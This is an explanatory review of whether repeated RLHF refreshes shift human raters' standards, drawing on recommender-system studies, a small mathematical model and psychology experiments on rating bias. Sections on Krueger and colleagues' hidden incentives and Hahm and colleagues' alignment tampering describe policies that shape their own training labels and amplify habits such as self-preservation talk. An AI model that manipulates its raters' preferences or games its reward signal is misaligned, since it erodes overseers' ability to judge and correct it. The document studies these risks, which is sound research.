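If answer A leads by 0.3 in substance and answer B leads by 1 in style, A's overall lead is $0.3 - w$, where $w$ is the weight the rater gives to style. She therefore favours A at the first three refreshes of the basic case and B from the fourth, although the answers haven't changed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, her chance of picking A falls only from 52.5% at the start to 47.5% in the long run, so detecting the shift from this pair alone would take a great many verdicts.

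The weight settles at $w_0/(1-bg)$, which is 0.4 in the basic case. At that weight, the raters' labels lead to a policy that keeps the raters where they are, so another refit changes nothing. A developer would see that the process had converged, even though her weight is twice what it would have been without the policy.

Comparing the first two rows separates the effect of exposure from the effect of feeding the labels back. If the developer freezes the reward model, the style level stays at 0.2, and reading the model's output raises the rater's weight on style to 0.3. Refitting the reward model on her labels raises her weight further, to the settling point, because each increase makes the next policy more confident. Pooling old and new labels slows this a little but doesn't change the settling point, because the old batches make up a shrinking share of the data. Replacing raters lowers the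 settling point, provided the new raters haven't been reading the same model's output at home.

If $bg$ reaches 1, the weight no longer settles at a finite value. At exactly 1 it rises by 0.1 at every refresh, and above 1 the steps grow. Because the threshold depends on the product, the weight could grow without limit even when raters are hardly impressionable, if the policy overreacts to small changes in reward. Wolf and colleagues worry about this kind of policy. Strong negative reactions can also keep the weight from settling. With $b = -1$ and $r = 1$, it alternates between 0.2 and 0 indefinitely.

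This mathematical model would stop describing real training well before the weight became enormous, because a penalty on distance from the starting policy limits $g$ and there is a limit to how confident an answer can be. The model also treats $w_0$ as constant, though other influences would change it. The most important unknown is $b$, and determining its sign would require experiments on people.

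The framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover this rater exactly, because it assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, no matter when the developer deploys it. A rater remembers earlier models, so her labels in June depend on what she read in March as well as on the current policy. The small model fits their assumption only when $r = 1$, where she adjusts completely between refreshes.

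### What comparisons and accuracy scores miss

Suppose the rater also becomes more generous and adds $a$ points to everything. When she compares two answers, the difference between their scores is

$$(s_A + wc_A + a) - (s_B + wc_B + a) = (s_A - s_B) + w(c_A - c_B)$$

The leniency shift $a$ cancels and the weight $w$ remains, but only if $a$ is the same for both answers. If a rater becomes more lenient only towards confident answers, that is a weight shift.

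Ratings on an absolute scale contain both changes, and the leniency shift can distort the reward model as well as inflate the scores. Suppose all of January's answers have style 0.2, all of June's have style 0.4, and their substance is equal. The rater still gives style a weight of 0.2 but has become 1 point more generous, so June's answers score 1.04 points higher. A reward model fitted to both batches can attribute that gap only to style, so it gives style a weight of 5.2 instead of 0.2 and strongly rewards confidence because the rater became more lenient.

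If both answers in a comparison are equally confident, $c_A - c_B$ is zero and $w$ drops out as well. Once a policy writes everything in one style, labels on its own answers provide almost no information about how much raters value that style, or whether they have come to value it more.

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same raters at the same time as the training labels, they reflect the same weight, and the test cannot detect that the weight has moved. For the pair above, the best possible reward model predicts A early on and B later, but it is right 52.5% of the time in both cases.

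Drift in the raters' standards can also raise the reward model's accuracy, because raters who rely more on one obvious feature are easier to predict. For two answers that differ only by 1 unit of style, a perfect reward model predicts the rater's choice correctly 55% of the time when raters give style a weight of 0.2, and 60% of the time when the weight is 0.4. Rising accuracy across refreshes could therefore mean that the reward model has improved or that the raters' taste has narrowed.

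### Side effects and incentives

All of this can happen without the policy aiming to change anyone. The policy's answers in March may lead a rater to reward confidence more in May, but the March update doesn't use her May labels. In the small model, the policy's style level $gw$ depends only on her current weight. A policy with an incentive to influence her would go beyond that level, accepting a lower score now in exchange for a more favourable rater later.

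In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. They call it *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. On these definitions, the incentive to shift raters' standards is probably present in repeated RLHF, and training on single answers hides it. Krueger and colleagues warn that the behaviour can still happen incidentally when the incentive is hidden. They also note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with neither, because people should be free to change their minds for good reasons and an incentive to preserve preferences would risk locking them in.

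Their experiments test for a hidden incentive. In one, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current turn, but cooperating raises the next turn's reward by a full point, so steady cooperation averages 0 and steady defection averages −½. The learner is set to maximise only the current reward, so it ought to defect. In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers whose average is zero. Deliberately predicting one of them badly makes the other easier to predict on the next step.

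Plain learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their learning rates. The reward stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed because selection favoured those that happened to have invested in their own future conditions. Shorter intervals between selections also made failure more common.

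Even without selection, an objective that covers only one step ahead doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed the game in 3 of 5 runs without selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the round before too, and it credited the current move with a reward that came from the earlier one.

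Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. The simulation assumed that showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and that users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster and produced larger, quicker changes in both the users' interests and the mix of users. For a given accuracy, it increased drift only when learners were more than 60% accurate, and it reduced drift when they were less accurate.

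The same kind of selection could occur in a refresh cycle if a developer trains several variants, lets raters work with them for a while, and keeps whichever gets the best later labels. Bob's incentive would then return through the developer's choices, even though no single training run rewards a model for its effect on later labels. The incentive would probably not be strong, because the five or six rounds Meta has described, with a handful of candidates in each, offer far less selection than Krueger's populations.

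The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next learner to use that copy. It brought behaviour close to normal in the two simple tests, except in some runs with small populations, but worked poorly in the recommender simulation.

The nearest equivalent in labelling is to have all raters judge all variants. The small model suggests that this would help against only one kind of influence. If a variant made raters more generous overall, its rivals would get the same bonus, but a variant that taught raters to value what it does best would keep most of the benefit. For example, suppose a plain variant has substance 1 and style 0.2, a showy one has substance 0.8 and style 1, and raters score each by adding its substance to its style times a weight. At the original weight of 0.2, the plain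 variant wins by 1.04 to 1.00. If each variant has its own team of raters, long exposure moves the weight to 0.3 for the plain variant's team and 0.7 for the showy variant's team, and the showy variant wins by 1.50 to 1.06. If one team reads both equally, its weight moves to 0.5 and the showy variant still wins, by 1.30 to 1.10.

### Two simulations with a labeller that never drifts

Wolf and colleagues tested whether refreshing the reward model prevents *overoptimisation*, which is essentially reward hacking. They ran the full cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training four times, with eight random seeds for most configurations. The policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the policy wrote a pair of answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion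 parameters chose the better one. The gold model stood in for the human raters and also measured the true quality of the results.

Repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. After one round, policies that moved far from their starting point collapsed to negative gold scores, but after four rounds they stayed positive however the labels were combined. The gap between fitted and gold scores narrowed each round, with little further gain after the third. Fitting to all labels so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample from each. Restarting the policy from its original version every round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round's version couldn't recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

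These results are good evidence that fresh labels correct a reward model that no longer matches its judge. They don't show what happens when the judge's standards change, because the gold model's parameters stayed the same from round one to round four, which corresponds to $b = 0$ in the small model. Pooling might have less of an advantage with human raters, since the older labels would then record older standards. The measure of success would also become ambiguous, because a narrowing gap between reward model and judge could mean either that the reward model had learned the judge's original standards or that both had converged on different ones.

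In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study a policy that distorts its own training labels. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to mention "AI" repeatedly in its good answers but not in its bad ones, mainly when the prompt contained the words "can you". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

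In 41.21% of the pairs, only the winning answer had the keyword, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. The resulting reward model gave the higher score to the version with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs that were otherwise similar, while GPT-4.1, the labeller, preferred the version without it in 79.4% of such pairs. The reward model had learned a preference from the labels that the labeller didn't have, even though the labeller's rankings were well founded. Training then raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. In tests that generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the same process amplified nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and talk of self-preservation.

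Picking the best of 16 answers raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when there was no real difference in quality. Using independent reward models that were biased against the keyword didn't prevent the increase, because the answers containing it really were better.

Hahm and colleagues then tested refreshing the reward model over five rounds. In each round, they took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, added the new pairs to the old ones, refitted the reward model and retrained the original policy. The keyword spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one, and more slowly in round four. In round five, the refreshed labels largely suppressed it, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

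The delay arose because hardly any new pair showed an answer losing because of the keyword "AI". By the second round, almost every answer from the best policy mentioned it, and the published shares imply that about 97% of the newly added pairs had it on both sides. Such pairs give no evidence for or against the keyword, just as two equally confident answers in the small model give none about confidence. They did dilute the misleading pairs, which fell from 41.21% to 16.88% of the data over five rounds.

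GPT-4.1 supplied the labels in every round, so this labeller couldn't drift either. The study also had 20 crowdworkers judge 50 prompts each. In 36.05% of their usable pairs, only the winner had the keyword, and in 1.31% only the loser did. This confirms that human raters would choose the same sort of answer when they first see it. The crowdworkers took part only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would have come to like the keyword for its own sake. Hahm and colleagues also deliberately built the link between keyword and quality into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

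The study shows that a habit can spread through several refreshes, and the reward model can come to favour it, while the raters' standards stay fixed. A developer who sees this pattern in real labels would need to rule out that explanation before attributing the pattern to drift in the raters' standards. If standards had drifted in the study, the habit could have weakened or grown stronger. Raters tired of reading about "AI" might have marked it down in the few pairs where it still made a difference. Raters who had read thousands of excellent answers full of the word might have begun to reward the word itself, and the fifth refresh could then have entrenched the habit instead of beginning to remove it.

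## What recommender systems show about induced preference change

A recommender system picks the videos, products or posts that a person sees, and learns from her reactions what to show next. This closely resembles the refresh cycle, but on a shorter timescale and with a platform's users in place of a labelling team. The small model above doesn't settle whether exposure makes people like what they see more or less. Recommender researchers faced that question long before anyone trained chatbots on ratings.

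Researchers had commercial and political reasons to ask whether recommender systems change people's preferences. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), cite estimates that recommendations could account for 10–30% of an online retailer's sales, and that customers might never have considered about two-thirds of the films they rented on Netflix without a recommendation. Critics also blamed recommenders for political extremism, and that criticism assumes that the systems change what people want as well as supplying it.

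### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The paper represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a list $x$. The item's value to her is the dot product $x \cdot u_t$. When the system offers her a selection of items, her chance of picking $x$ is proportional to its share of the selection times $e^{\beta x \cdot u_t}$. If the selection contains two equally common items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra factor $\beta$ for how consistently she picks the one she prefers.

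The method has three steps:

1. *Predict.* The researchers train a neural network on records of what past recommenders offered and what users picked. Nobody records preferences directly, so the network outputs a guess about the user's next preferences, the choice formula turns the guess into a predicted pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real picks. To forecast an unreleased recommender, they let it make an offer, simulate the user's pick, add both to her history and repeat.
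2. *Estimate a reference.* The same network forecasts how her preferences would move under a recommender that chooses at random. Ideally the reference would be a person who could see all the content and had full control over how her tastes developed, but no such data exist. The researchers also use a cruder reference, her initial preferences held fixed.
3. *Penalise the difference.* They measure how much better the picked items suit the user as she has become than as she would have been:

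$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Subtracting a fraction $\lambda$ of this difference from the score leaves $(1-\lambda)\,x_t \cdot u_t + \lambda\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{ref}}$ at each step. The penalized score is therefore a weighted average of two scores, one under the user's actual preferences and one under the preferences she would otherwise have had. Carroll and his co-authors gave equal weight to her current preferences, her initial ones and those she would have had under the random recommender. This combines three of the eight objectives above, namely real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward.

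They tested the method on simulated users, who moved at each step towards preferences that promised them more engagement. All the users started with similar tastes. The simulation made users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so a system could score higher by moving users towards those tastes. The network learned from 7,500 histories of 10 steps each. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 histories, for systems trained directly on the simulated users.

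| Recommender | Score by users' preferences at the time | Score by their initial preferences | Score by preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

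The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced, but slightly below zero when judged by the users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty raised the score by initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered the score by current preferences by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

The one-step recommender in the first row is the closest to ordinary training against a reward model. It gained nothing from later changes in its users, yet the items it led them to pick scored 3.70 points higher by their actual preferences than by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. That gap is 43% of the long-term system's, which was 8.58 points.

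A company would have to rely on the network's forecasts, because it wouldn't know the true rule for how its users' preferences change. When the researchers used the network to evaluate the long-term system without a penalty, it estimated the gap at 3.53 instead of 8.58, missing more than half of the drift. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, so it could help a developer choose between them.

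These experiments don't measure how real people change, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which influencing users would increase the recommender's reward. The method also needs records from many different recommenders. A labelling team may see only a few versions of one model, which leaves a network little data for learning how raters would respond to a different model.

### Ratings that move towards a displayed prediction

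Experiments on people began with a simpler kind of influence, the display of a predicted rating. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film recommender to re-rate films they had already rated. Users who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings as before. When the screen showed a prediction set one point above or below a user's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move in that direction. Cosley and colleagues report that users followed the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although users could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

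The users in that study were rating films from memory, and a vague memory might be easy to sway. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) therefore tested people immediately after they had watched or read something. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched a 23½-minute sitcom episode they had not seen before and rated it from 1 to 5. A control group of 29 saw no predicted rating. The other six groups, of 28 to 31 people each, saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, supposedly calculated for them. Some saw the prediction before the episode and others after it. Some of those who saw it before also read that the system was "in its early stages of development".

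The second experiment shifted a working recommender's real predictions up or down. In the third, on jokes, each participant saw predictions shifted by various amounts. Ratings moved towards the displayed number in proportion to the shift. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed. Adomavicius and his co-authors conclude that people were not simply repeating a number they happened to have in mind.

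The recommender is then trained on these ratings and tested against them. Suppose a viewer who would have given $t$ stars sees a prediction of $p$ and gives $t + k(p-t)$, where $k$ is the strength of the pull. The system's measured error is then $(1-k)$ times its true error. If $k$ were 0.3, a prediction that is wrong by one star would look wrong by only 0.7, because the prediction influenced the rating used to check it.

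*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that algorithms did poorly at correcting such ratings afterwards, probably because the pull varies between people and between items. It recommends preventing the bias when people enter their ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the pull, but no design removed it.

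This kind of influence can reach a rater only if the labelling tool shows her a score or a suggested verdict. It would still affect pairwise comparisons, because the gap she sees between two answers would move towards the gap the system predicts. But a prediction can change how a person rates one episode without changing her standards. These experiments don't show whether people would judge the next episode differently without seeing a prediction, as policy-induced drift would require.

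### Models that start from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that simulations of changing tastes should start from effects that psychologists have measured. They criticize Carroll's simulation for borrowing its rule for users from economic theory without showing that the rule applies to people using recommenders. Their models cover three effects, which shift tastes in different directions.

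*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment that they review, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in various proportions. Each additional viewing raised the attractiveness of a given proportion by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. Curmei and her co-authors model the effect as a step from the person's taste $\pi_t$ towards the item shown, $v_t$:

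$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma_E (v_t - \pi_t)$$

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of pleasure to fade. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object liked it 4.5 points less, on a 100-point scale, over three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between 10 seconds and one minute into it. Liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. The formula has the person's taste return to a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$, whatever the system shows:

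$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma_A (\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

This doesn't quite match the experiments, in which people tired of one particular thing. Someone who is sick of a song, or of the phrase a chatbot usually opens with, may like it less than she did at first, and a return to baseline can't produce that.

In *operant conditioning*, a person's taste moves towards an item that turns out better than her recent experience led her to expect, and away from one that turns out worse. If raters respond this way, they might come to like a new model version because it exceeds the expectations set by the last one, then like it less once they have got used to it.

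These findings don't settle even the sign of $b$ for raters. Much of the research on mere exposure uses stimuli that are meaningless to the participants, such as Japanese characters they can't read, while the adaptation studies use things that people enjoy from the start. A rater might therefore come to like a mannerism that she barely noticed at first and tire of one that she initially found charming. This is a guess from experiments on stickers and songs, since none of these studies had people judge written answers.

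The formulas do show why the variety of what people see matters. In simulations with mere exposure alone, a recommender that chose at random left users' tastes wandering around the middle of the range. One that kept showing the same item drew them all the way to it. Adding adaptation limits the movement. If the system shows one item constantly, the two pulls balance at

$$\pi^* = \frac{\gamma_E\, v + \gamma_A\, \bar\pi}{\gamma_E + \gamma_A}$$

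With $\gamma_E = 0.1$ and $\gamma_A = 0.01$, values that appear in the simulations, the person ends up 91% of the way from her baseline to the item. If the exposure then stops, half of the shift disappears after 69 steps. Nobody has estimated these constants for raters, but researchers could look for a similar decay by having raters judge the same pairs before and after a month away from the model.

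Curmei and colleagues prove that no mixture of their three effects can make preferences grow without limit, and they criticise models that predict unlimited growth as implausible. Their own formula for operant conditioning also gives an odd result: simulated users swing between enthusiasm and near-total boredom, a pattern the researchers did not find in the psychological literature. They ran only simulations and say the models need testing on real data.

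One of those simulations shows how changing tastes can mislead a developer. In it, a recommender offered only content in the direction the user's taste had just moved. This recommender did worse than a standard one for users with fixed tastes. For users subject to mere exposure, it did better on both engagement and variety of content, the two things a responsible developer might track, because it kept shifting their tastes.

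### Experiments that found little change in attitudes

If recommenders changed people as easily as some simulations suggest, experiments with real content should detect it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week later, they used a YouTube-like website, where they watched a starting video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while the others got an even split. Afterwards, everyone answered policy questions again, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

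The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on that index. Almost all the effects of the slanted recommendations on policy views were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

People did change what they watched. Among conservatives, the slanted recommendations lowered the liberal share of chosen videos by 12 percentage points, and among liberals they raised it by 6. Picking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points because the mix of videos on offer had changed. A system that treats clicks as preferences could wrongly record this as a change in taste, and a developer could make the same mistake with raters' labels when the answers being rated change.

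In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference, but moderates ended up with different views depending on whether they had watched liberal or conservative videos.

Other experiments had similar results. Liu and his co-authors cite one by Haroon and others in which nudging more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. They also cite a few experiments that did find polarisation, and describe the evidence as mixed.

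Their sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for this kind of research. In their review of comparable experiments published in the same journal over a decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds. But they say their results can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, and a rater passes 23 minutes of exposure early on her first morning.

### From viewers to raters

Political attitudes may also be a poor proxy for standards of quality. Someone's view on gun control has usually had years to settle, and her party, friends and newspaper keep reinforcing it. Many raters have probably never considered how to weigh a confident tone against a small error until the job requires them to decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations might have more effect on less prominent issues, where opinions move more easily. Adomavicius and colleagues build on research showing that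 people often form a preference only when someone asks for one. The null results are therefore much more reassuring for labels that depend on political or moral convictions than for labels on tone, length or layout.

The experiment on product proportions is a closer match. People came to like a feature that many objects can share, and they probably had no firm opinion about it beforehand. But they only said how attractive it was, and no one in any of these experiments was asked to give up accuracy for more of the feature.

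Raters also have less choice about what they see. Liu and his co-authors suggest that freedom of choice can weaken persuasion, because fewer people then watch opposing views that might change their minds. The clearest effects on moderates came from videos the researchers assigned. A rater can't skip an answer whose style she dislikes, so the results for assigned videos are the better guide to her situation, and they leave more room for influence than the study's main result does.

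Instructions work in the other direction. Unlike a viewer, who answers only for herself, a rater has guidelines and may hear from a supervisor if she departs from them. Guidelines should protect whatever they spell out, such as how to treat a factual error, but they offer less protection for qualities left to her judgement. The close attention the job demands might also weaken the effect of mere exposure, if scrutiny works like the presentations that reduced that effect from 0.2 points to 0.03. No one has tested this on raters.

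The largest difference is probably in the variety of what people see. A video feed mixes the work of many creators, so no single style dominates, whereas a rater reads thousands of answers from a few closely related models, and the same habits recur whatever the topic. In the mere exposure formula, the rater's case is much closer to the system that repeats one item than to the one that chooses at random.

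A personalised recommender responds to each user separately, so a user's clicks shape her own feed and two users can drift in opposite directions. A reward model pools the whole team's labels, so a rater whose standards change hardly affects the answers she will read next month. Changes in raters' standards noticeably affect those answers only when many raters shift the same way, which is plausible because they all read answers from the same policy. Their agreement with one another could then stay high, or even rise, while their standards shifted together.

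## Experiments on how earlier outputs shift a rater's scores

A rater judges each answer with earlier answers in mind. Experiments in several fields have tested how this affects her scores, often by keeping one item the same and changing what people see before it. The earlier items do shift scores, but in most of these experiments the scores seem to move up or down together, which pairwise comparisons would not show.

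### The same step from a bad dog and a good one

Algorithms that learn from live human feedback have often assumed that a trainer's reaction to an action depends only on the behaviour she wants to teach. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it also depends on how the learner has been behaving. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with 0 meaning they did nothing.

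Participants first learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and saw examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved this way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants scored the same first step.

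| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The scores for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and his co-authors don't state how many people took part.

They explain the result with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

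$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 1, 2 and 3. While the dog nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 1. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −1, although it is still worth 2. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this good teaching, because the trainer can praise a half-right move early on and discourage it later.

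A single chatbot answer has no later steps, so $Q$ is the answer's quality and $V$ is the average quality of the policy's answers. As the policy improves, $V$ rises and the same answer's score, $Q - V$, falls. An answer of quality 3 scores 1 when the average is 2, and 0 when the average reaches 3. Raters who scored this way would give every batch an average of zero, however good the policy became, and a reward model fitted to raw scores from several batches would undervalue the policy's improvements. In a pairwise comparison, the rater subtracts the same $V$ from both answers, so $V$ cancels.

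The researchers demonstrated a related problem with a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a pink ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for staying, it drove forward. The robot's learning algorithm, TAMER, treated each piece of feedback as an estimate of the action's fixed value, so a single reward after a burst of them lowered the estimate. The researchers' own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the robot's current behavior, so any reward for staying makes staying more likely. A reward model fitted to raw scores, like TAMER, treats each score as an estimate of a fixed value.

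The advantage function doesn't perfectly fit the scores in the dog experiment. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants scored it well below zero. The good dog should have received the lowest score because it had got worse, but it didn't. Participants may have expected progress and penalized dogs that didn't improve, or they may have judged most dogs against the ideal route and made an exception for the bad one to encourage it.

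The trainers were also teaching, so they may have praised a dog that was performing badly for a mediocre step to encourage it, while knowing the step was mediocre. In that case, their standards hadn't changed. Raters who have to say how good an answer is have less reason to be encouraging, so the effect may be weaker in labelling.

### When bad items become rare

A similar shift occurs when people aren't teaching anyone. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort items into two categories and then made one category rare. In the study most like labelling, 84 Harvard students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which had been classed as ethical, ambiguous or unethical based on other people's ratings. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. That share stayed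 the same for half the students and fell to about 4% for the rest.

The students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it cures itching. Students who saw the steady mix rejected such proposals as often at the end as at the beginning.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with coloured dots. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue, and when blue dots became more common, the effect reversed. Warning participants that blue dots would become rare didn't prevent the shift, nor did telling them to be consistent, even when they were offered money for following the instruction. This suggests that a developer may not be able to keep raters' standards steady by asking them to.

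As a policy improves, bad answers become rarer. Raters who mark each answer as safe or unsafe, as Llama 2's did, might then flag milder and milder problems, and the recorded share of unsafe answers would fall more slowly than the true share. A developer who didn't notice this shift in the raters' cut-off could wrongly conclude that safety training had stopped working.

The opposite can happen too. Visual search studies, such as those on finding tumours in scans, have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the conflict between these two findings. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction can depend on whether people are told after each item if they were right. Levari's participants got no such feedback, and raters seldom get it on every label, so raters seem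 more likely to grow stricter. Regularly scoring them against reference labels might instead lead them to overlook rare faults.

The effects of a change in the mix of items can also outlast those items. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of judgements about skin lesions, reports effects that persist from one block of images to the next. That interval is still much shorter than the weeks between two refreshes.

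### Contrast and assimilation

Psychologists say that a judgement shows *contrast* when it moves away from what came before, and *assimilation* when it moves towards it. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found both at once in the same people. In their first experiment, 25 female students rated photographs of 80 men's faces from 1 to 8, going through the set twice in random order. The average rating from a separate group served as each face's underlying value. For each student, the researchers fitted

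$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_t + \beta_2 R_{t-1} + \beta_3 S_{t-1}$$

where $R_t$ is her rating of the current face, $S_t$ is that face's value, and $R_{t-1}$ and $S_{t-1}$ are the rating and value of the face before it. In standardised units, the previous face's value had an average effect of −0.11, which is contrast, and the student's own previous rating had an effect of 0.21, which is assimilation. The contrast appeared in all 25 students and the assimilation in 24.

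Later experiments helped separate the causes of contrast and assimilation. Telling people the previous item's value removed the contrast but only weakened the assimilation. Answering aloud instead of pressing a key also weakened the assimilation. When faces alternated with ringtones, ratings showed no contrast with the immediately preceding item but still moved towards the previous rating. Huang and colleagues conclude that contrast comes from perception, while assimilation comes from anchoring on one's own last answer, strengthened by the habit of pressing the same key.

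These effects would cause little drift in raters' standards as a policy steadily improves, because the contrast and the assimilation almost cancel. Suppose every face in the series became one point more attractive. The average coefficients in raw points are 1.094 for the current face, −0.226 for the previous face and 0.213 for the previous rating, so ratings would settle about $(1.094 - 0.226)/(1 - 0.213) \approx 1.10$ points higher. Making only one face a point more attractive raises its rating by 1.09, so raters with these habits would give an improved policy nearly full credit. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same when the whole series changes, which Huang's experiments didn't test. Levari's results suggest that a sustained change in the mix has an additional effect.

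Whether ratings show assimilation or contrast may depend on how people group the items. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes earlier research in which judges' scores for successive gymnasts showed assimilation when the judges believed the gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed the countries differed. If raters of language models behave similarly, telling them about a new model version could alone make them judge it against the old one. A developer who wants comparable scores might do better not to announce the new version.

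### The same research idea three weeks later

All these effects appeared within a single session. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested an interval closer to the time between reward model refreshes. They surveyed 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University twice, with a median gap of 23 days. In each wave, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one control idea taken from a published paper near their field. The control idea was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would be repeated. Participants scored each idea for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight narrower qualities, such as originality and clarity.

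Individual scores were unstable. The test-retest reliability of overall quality was 0.586 (1 would mean that every participant repeated her first score exactly), and a participant's score had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her view had changed. The control idea's score rose by 0.44 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average drift in the paper's title was not statistically significant. It was significant only under some ways of removing outliers.

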